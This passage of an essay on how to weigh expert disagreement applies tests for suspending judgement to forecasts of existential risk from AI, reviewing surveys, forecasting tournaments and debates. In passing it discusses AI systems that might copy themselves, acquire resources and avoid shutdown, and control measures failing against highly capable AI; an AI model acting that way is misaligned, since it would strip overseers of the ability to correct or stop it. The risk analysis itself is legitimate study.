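How strongly a majority of experts supports an answer depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. Suppose 100 experts each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question that looked like a toss-up beforehand, and they split 55 to 45. If their errors are independent, each expert who chooses an answer multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each who rejects it divides them by 1.5. The majority's answer leads by 10 experts, so its odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. Real experts share teachers, data and methods, so the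 true odds are probably far lower, and a 55–45 split may be little better than a tie.

### Two objections to giving way

Critics complain that the equal-weight view would make people spineless, since they would have to give up their convictions on almost everything their clever friends dispute. McGlynn (2007) describes Elga's reply through the example of Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Ann admires Beth's intelligence and education but is unlikely to regard her as a true peer on this question. Ann may well react this way, but the same reasoning makes it easy for partisans to dismiss one another, and it doesn't help an observer who has no side.

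In *Defending Philosophy in the Face of Systematic Disagreement*, Goldberg holds that belief is unjustified when a disagreement among peers is part of a wider dispute, has a substantial following on each side, and has lasted through continued argument. But philosophers can still reasonably regard a view as defensible and argue for it, so researchers who suspend judgement on a theory can keep working on it.

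The other objection is that the equal-weight view undermines itself. The view is, as Weatherson notes, a philosophical position, and able philosophers such as Kelly reject it, so its supporters seem bound to lose confidence in it. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen admitted that he was significantly less confident in this kind of view than he would be if all excellent epistemologists endorsed it, but added jokingly that he was a bit more confident than the view allows.

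Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, answers that people should give ground on many subjects but not on disagreement itself. Some critics find this exception arbitrary, and Christensen's reply seems better. Suppose you think about a claim for ten minutes and accept it, then learn that a thousand people, most of them cleverer and better informed than you, have studied it at length and independently rejected it. You should surely give it up. But if a thousand such people rejected that principle, you would have to give it up too. So a plausible rule can sometimes require you to stop believing it, and that doesn't make the rule false. In any case, a diner who comes to doubt the equal-weight view gains no new reason to think that the share is $43.

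### Deep disagreement

The diners can settle their dispute with a calculator because they both trust calculators. In a deep disagreement, the parties also dispute the basic assumptions or standards of evidence they would need to settle it. A geologist who dates rocks by radioactive decay and a creationist who treats scripture as the final authority on the Earth's age will make little progress by comparing measurements. Such disputes fit Sextus's argument best, because each side rejects the kind of proof the other offers.

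Robert Fogelin argued in a 1985 paper that people can't rationally resolve a disagreement when they have no common ground to argue from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Feldman among those who disagree. Whether Fogelin is right depends partly on what "resolve" means. If it means getting the two sides to agree, he may often be right. But if it means working out what each side ought to believe, there can be a rational resolution that one side never accepts. Sometimes that resolution is to suspend judgement, which Feldman recommends when neither side has an advantage.

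Deep disagreement isn't enough to justify suspending judgement. If it were, anyone could oblige everyone else to suspend judgement by rejecting the usual standards of evidence. Radioactive decay is still evidence of the Earth's age even if a creationist refuses to count it.

### Choosing between experts

The philosopher John Hardwig claimed that a novice's trust in experts has to be blind. Alvin Goldman disagreed and, in a 2001 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, described five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

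- the arguments the rival experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- assessments by people who can judge expertise, including formal qualifications
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

The experts' arguments are probably the hardest evidence for a novice to use, because a fluent speaker can sound more convincing than a correct one. Agreement from other experts adds little if they copied one another. Qualifications and interests can be decisive, but often both sides are well qualified and both have something to gain. A track record is especially useful because a novice can check whether a forecast of rain came true without knowing any meteorology. The record has to be on similar questions, though, since a surgeon's excellent results in the operating theatre are weak evidence that the surgeon is right about a new vaccine.

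### Tests for suspending judgement

These arguments suggest five tests. Disagreement among experts gives a reader a strong reason to suspend judgement on a claim, and the suspension matters in practice, when:

1. The experts disagree about that very claim.
2. The camps are comparable in competence, information and independent support.
3. No track record or experiment separates them.
4. The disagreement survives a full exchange of evidence.
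5. The range of answers covers ones that call for different actions.

A dispute over whether the universe is 13 or 13.7 billion years old gives no reason to suspend judgement about the claim that it is 6,000 years old. If the camps aren't comparable, or one has a much better record, the reader has a reason to side with the better one. When experts haven't yet compared their evidence, a reader may still need to suspend judgement, but only until they do.

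The fifth test is whether being undecided makes any practical difference. If one engineer thinks a bridge can carry 40 tonnes and another thinks 50, a reader who has no idea which of them is right can still drive a small car across it.

A reader who has suspended judgement should also be prepared to form a view if the dispute is settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the shape of the Earth was once contentious and no longer is, while disputes over free will look likely to last.

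Bennett's exception to the fallacy is a good case for trying out the tests. Suppose Dr Adams prescribes medicine A, Dr Brown prescribes medicine B, and each says the other's medicine would kill the patient. The patient wants to know which medicine is safe, and the doctors disagree about exactly that. They agree that one of the two is lethal, but this doesn't help the patient choose.

Bennett doesn't give enough detail to tell whether the doctors are comparable. If Adams treats the illness every week and Brown last saw a case in medical school, the patient should probably believe Adams. There may be trial results for both medicines, or a test for an allergy to one of them. The doctors should also talk to each other. Brown may have noticed that the patient already takes a drug that reacts badly with A, and telling Adams could quickly settle the dispute.

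Christensen describes two doctors who have shared all their evidence and still favour different theories of a patient's illness, because one gives more weight to a theory's simplicity and the other to its fit with the data. Each is about 65% confident in the theory they favour, and the theories require incompatible treatments. If Adams and Brown are in the same position, and there is no other relevant difference between them, the patient should suspend judgement about which of them is right.

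The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can suspend judgement about a claim but not about an action, so the patient still has to choose what to do, and refusing both medicines is one of the choices. If the patient treats the two doctors as equally likely to be right, taking either medicine carries a 50% risk of being poisoned. Taking neither is then safer if the untreated illness has a less than 50% chance of being fatal, and a third medicine that both doctors consider safe might be better still. A patient who instead decided that doctors know nothing might take both medicines, even though Adams and Brown agree that this would be fatal.

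## Applying the tests to experts and forecasters on AI risk

Some AI researchers think advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take away its control over its future. People in the field call an estimate of this chance a "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from well-known figures. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the chance below 0.01%, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.9%. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, gives 10 to 20%. A reader of this list could easily conclude that nobody knows anything about the danger, and stop worrying about it.

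*Red teaming existential risk from AI* comes close to this argument. It says we "ought to dismiss long-range forecasts with low confidence scores" and should attend to harms we can already observe. This isn't quite inflation of conflict, because the objection would still apply if every forecaster gave the same low-confidence answer. Even so, dismissing a forecast doesn't show that the risk is small.

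### What the experts answered, and how many

The list may exaggerate how much the experts disagree, because they weren't all answering the same question. "Doom" can mean extinction or a permanent loss of control, and some estimates depend on what people do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a 50% chance of disaster if we press ahead as fast as we can. Someone who expects governments to slow AI companies down could agree and still give a much lower overall figure.

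A list of famous people also doesn't show how common each view is. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the answers to one question, on the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of those surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as extinction. Yampolskiy's near-certainty is therefore unusual, but the field has not ruled the danger out.

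The answers depend heavily on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5%, probably in part because worried people were more likely to attend. Surveys of experts have the same problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them, so a reader can't tell from the correlation whose opinion to discount.

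### The forecasters' record so far

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) tried to persuade one another, with little success. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.38%.

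Their short-term forecasts are easier to check. The superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters' date was about ten years too late and the experts' about five. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* adds that superforecasters gave only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI later achieved, though this is a second-hand report.

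The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one survey in which the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems.

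Experts on the panel also disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous math problems, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them gave it at least an 81% chance and another quarter gave it 30% or less. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's AI agents had solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem. The experts' disagreement didn't mean the question was unanswerable, and those who thought a solution unlikely were wrong.

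These misses look like a shared error, since experts and superforecasters both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. But the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters' combined predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks. Superforecasters also don't always expect slower progress than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey, begun in April 2026, in which superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. And people who underestimate how capable AI will be don't necessarily underestimate its dangers.

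Even careful readers can misread such forecasts. A correction to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* explains that the experts had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. The panel's first report had appeared to give their forecast, 23%, as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of their colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered 25%.

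### Eight weeks of argument

To find out why the tournament's two groups disagreed, the Institute brought 22 people together in April and May 2023 for an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents carry out jointly. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The organisers expected the other eleven, the "concerned" group, to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups doesn't measure how divided the whole field is, but the study is still a good test of whether discussion can close such a gap.

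The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group in which they summarised each other's views. The sceptics also read background material, and most of them questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

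Afterwards, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Persuasion explained little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Each side could list most of the other's arguments. Sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for danger is theoretical. The concerned group pointed to rapid progress, commercial pressure to be incautious, and the unsolved problem of alignment, which is getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. But when the sceptics summarised the case for concern, they left out the first claim on the concerned group's list, that *survival* would require many things to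 go right. This omission may be important because it suggests that each side saw its own prediction as the default and expected the other to justify a long chain of events.

The groups were much closer on some questions than on others. These are their median answers:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final answer) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
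| By 2100, AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Severe harm" here includes extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole thousand years. So citing the sceptics as proof that AI is harmless misreads them. Several called their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

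Rosenberg and colleagues trace the gap to four expectations: how soon AI will far surpass people at everything, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for it, and how well society will respond. It is hard to explain why the sceptics were confident that AI would outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100, yet expected humans to remain in charge for another 350 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists this as a question for future research.

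### Whether the disagreement is deep

The groups differed in their standards of evidence and starting assumptions, as parties to a deep disagreement do. The concerned group was more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

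The concerned participants and the sceptics also trusted different people. The organisers asked participants how they would react if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds.

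But some of the same observations would change both groups' estimates. One question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If so, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If not, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to about 23%. These shared tests make the dispute about AI only partly deep, whereas a creationist who rejects radioactive dating offers geologists no such test.

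The disagreement could still last a long time. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer to the METR question would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Other questions mattered even less. If AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, the median sceptic would be at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%, the same as their final forecasts. AI's recent successes in mathematics have therefore probably done little to settle the argument.

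### When and whether

Some apparent disagreements about whether AI is dangerous are largely about dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. Erdil gave it around 20%.

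Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so it would be a mistake to infer that Erdil thinks such AI is far-fetched. If one forecaster expects a flood next year and another expects it in 14 years, people in the valley shouldn't conclude that there will be no flood. Patel had expected a debate but found that the two agreed on a lot, including that civilisation needs a plan.

Erdil and Kokotajlo did disagree about how well AIs that greatly outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and about whether it is reassuring that today's AIs mostly seem nice. No date would settle that disagreement. The dates matter too, because they affect what to do now. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, while Kokotajlo thinks we will probably lose control of AI unless the companies slow down substantially.

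### What opposed camps accept

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the best-known critics of forecasts like Kokotajlo's. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will transform the economy gradually, much as electricity did. Later that year they joined Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a list of eleven points of agreement published in Asterisk. It grew out of a two-day workshop where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

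Several of the shared points bear directly on risk:

- Nobody has solved alignment, and tests will often miss the ways in which AI systems are misaligned.
- People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is.
- Current AIs should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
- Developers should be open about their safety measures, with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.
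- Governments need the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous and could be catastrophic.

The two sides still disagree about whether AI research can speed itself up dramatically or will have to wait for slow feedback from the real world. *AI 2027* also argues that without alignment, other ways of controlling AI will fail once it becomes much more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor have more faith in those other controls.

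Opponents can agree on something false. All five, for example, expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The Navier–Stokes solution already makes that expectation look doubtful.

### The case against using the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier made a more serious case against p(doom) than the fallacy does. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they mention the lack of consensus among researchers but don't rely on it. They consider three ways to justify a probability and argue that none of them works here:

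- **Past cases:** insurers can count car accidents, but there are no earlier cases of extinction by AI to count.
- **Theory:** astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI and society.
- **Judgement:** a forecaster's opinion deserves weight if the forecaster has a good record, but nobody can build up a record on events that are unique or extremely rare.

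Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that some kind of event has a 0.1% chance of happening. A forecaster who always says 1% will do worse, on average, than one who always says 0.1%, but only by (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. Exaggerating the risk tenfold barely worsens the score, so it would be hard to tell the two forecasters apart even from a very long record.

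titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, makes a related point about data. Deaths caused by AI so far would probably suggest a very low risk of extinction, but they tell us about today's AI, and people are worried about future systems.

In reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities hold people accountable, because others can check whose predictions about AI progress are consistently accurate. This is a good defence of short-term forecasts, but it doesn't justify a figure for extinction by 2100, since being right about next year's benchmarks is weak evidence that someone is right about extinction.

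A better reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk. Officials who ignore it because nobody can measure it are acting as if it were small, and they have no better evidence that it is small than that it is large. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would be useful even if the risk were negligible. They also argue that restricting AI development could increase the risk, but the same uncertainty should make them cautious about that claim.

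### Acting without a reliable number

A reader has good reason to suspend judgement about whether 0.12% or 20% is closer to the truth. The groups gave very different answers to the same question, and eight weeks of discussion barely moved them. It is hard to say which group is better qualified, because the concerned group knows more about AI and the sceptics have better forecasting records. Rosenberg and colleagues note, however, that most evidence on such forecasting comes from geopolitical questions no more than two years ahead.

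Being undecided between two figures doesn't justify acting as if the lower one were true, let alone as if the risk were zero. If a reader thinks each group is equally likely to be right, the reader's own probability of catastrophe is the average of the two figures, (0.12% + 20%) / 2, or about 10%. To get below 1%, the reader would have to be more than 95% sure that the sceptics were right.

Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

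- Sceptics: 0.0012 / 0.9988 ≈ 0.0012
- Concerned: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
- Geometric mean: √(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173
- As a probability: 0.0173 / 1.0173 ≈ 1.7%

With the groups' starting medians of 0.10% and 25%, the plain average is about 12.6% and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.8%. In a discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, its author defends the geometric mean of odds as a default but accepts that there are reasonable arguments for the plain average. The average makes sense if one group is right and we don't know which. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups have read the same evidence with different errors, but one extreme answer can change it a lot. Combining the sceptics' lowest starting estimate, 0.0000001%, with 25% gives a geometric mean of about 0.002%, while the plain average is still 12.5%.

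In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts for more than one number. They would divide 100% among their certainty that there will be a catastrophe, their certainty that there won't be, and how much they don't know. The first part is their "belief" in catastrophe, and the first and third together are its "plausibility". The implied probability of catastrophe is the first part divided by the sum of the first two.

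Two experts could therefore disagree 250-fold about a probability without disagreeing about the evidence for danger. For example, a sceptic who answers 0.05%, 49.95% and 50% has an implied probability of 0.1%, while a concerned expert who answers 0.05%, 0.15% and 99.8% has one of 25%. They are equally certain of catastrophe and differ only in how much evidence they see against it. These answers are invented, because nobody put the questions to the participants.

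The concerned expert's plausibility would be 99.85%, and Lohn suggests that alarmingly large plausibilities may motivate more aggressive policies. That would risk the opposite mistake to inflation of conflict, treating disagreement or ignorance as proof of danger. Plausibility is high for anything we know almost nothing about. If we are equally ignorant about whether AI will cure every disease, that outcome is also highly plausible, but its plausibility would not justify closing hospitals.

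How much the disagreement matters depends on the proposed measure. A measure that removed a tenth of the risk would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.012 percentage points if the sceptics are right, and by 2 points, about 170 times as much, if the concerned group is right. Independent audits are cheap enough that they could be worth having in either case, and critics with views as different as Kapoor's and Kokotajlo's support them. A long worldwide pause would cost far more, and a government considering one would have to judge which group is closer to the truth.
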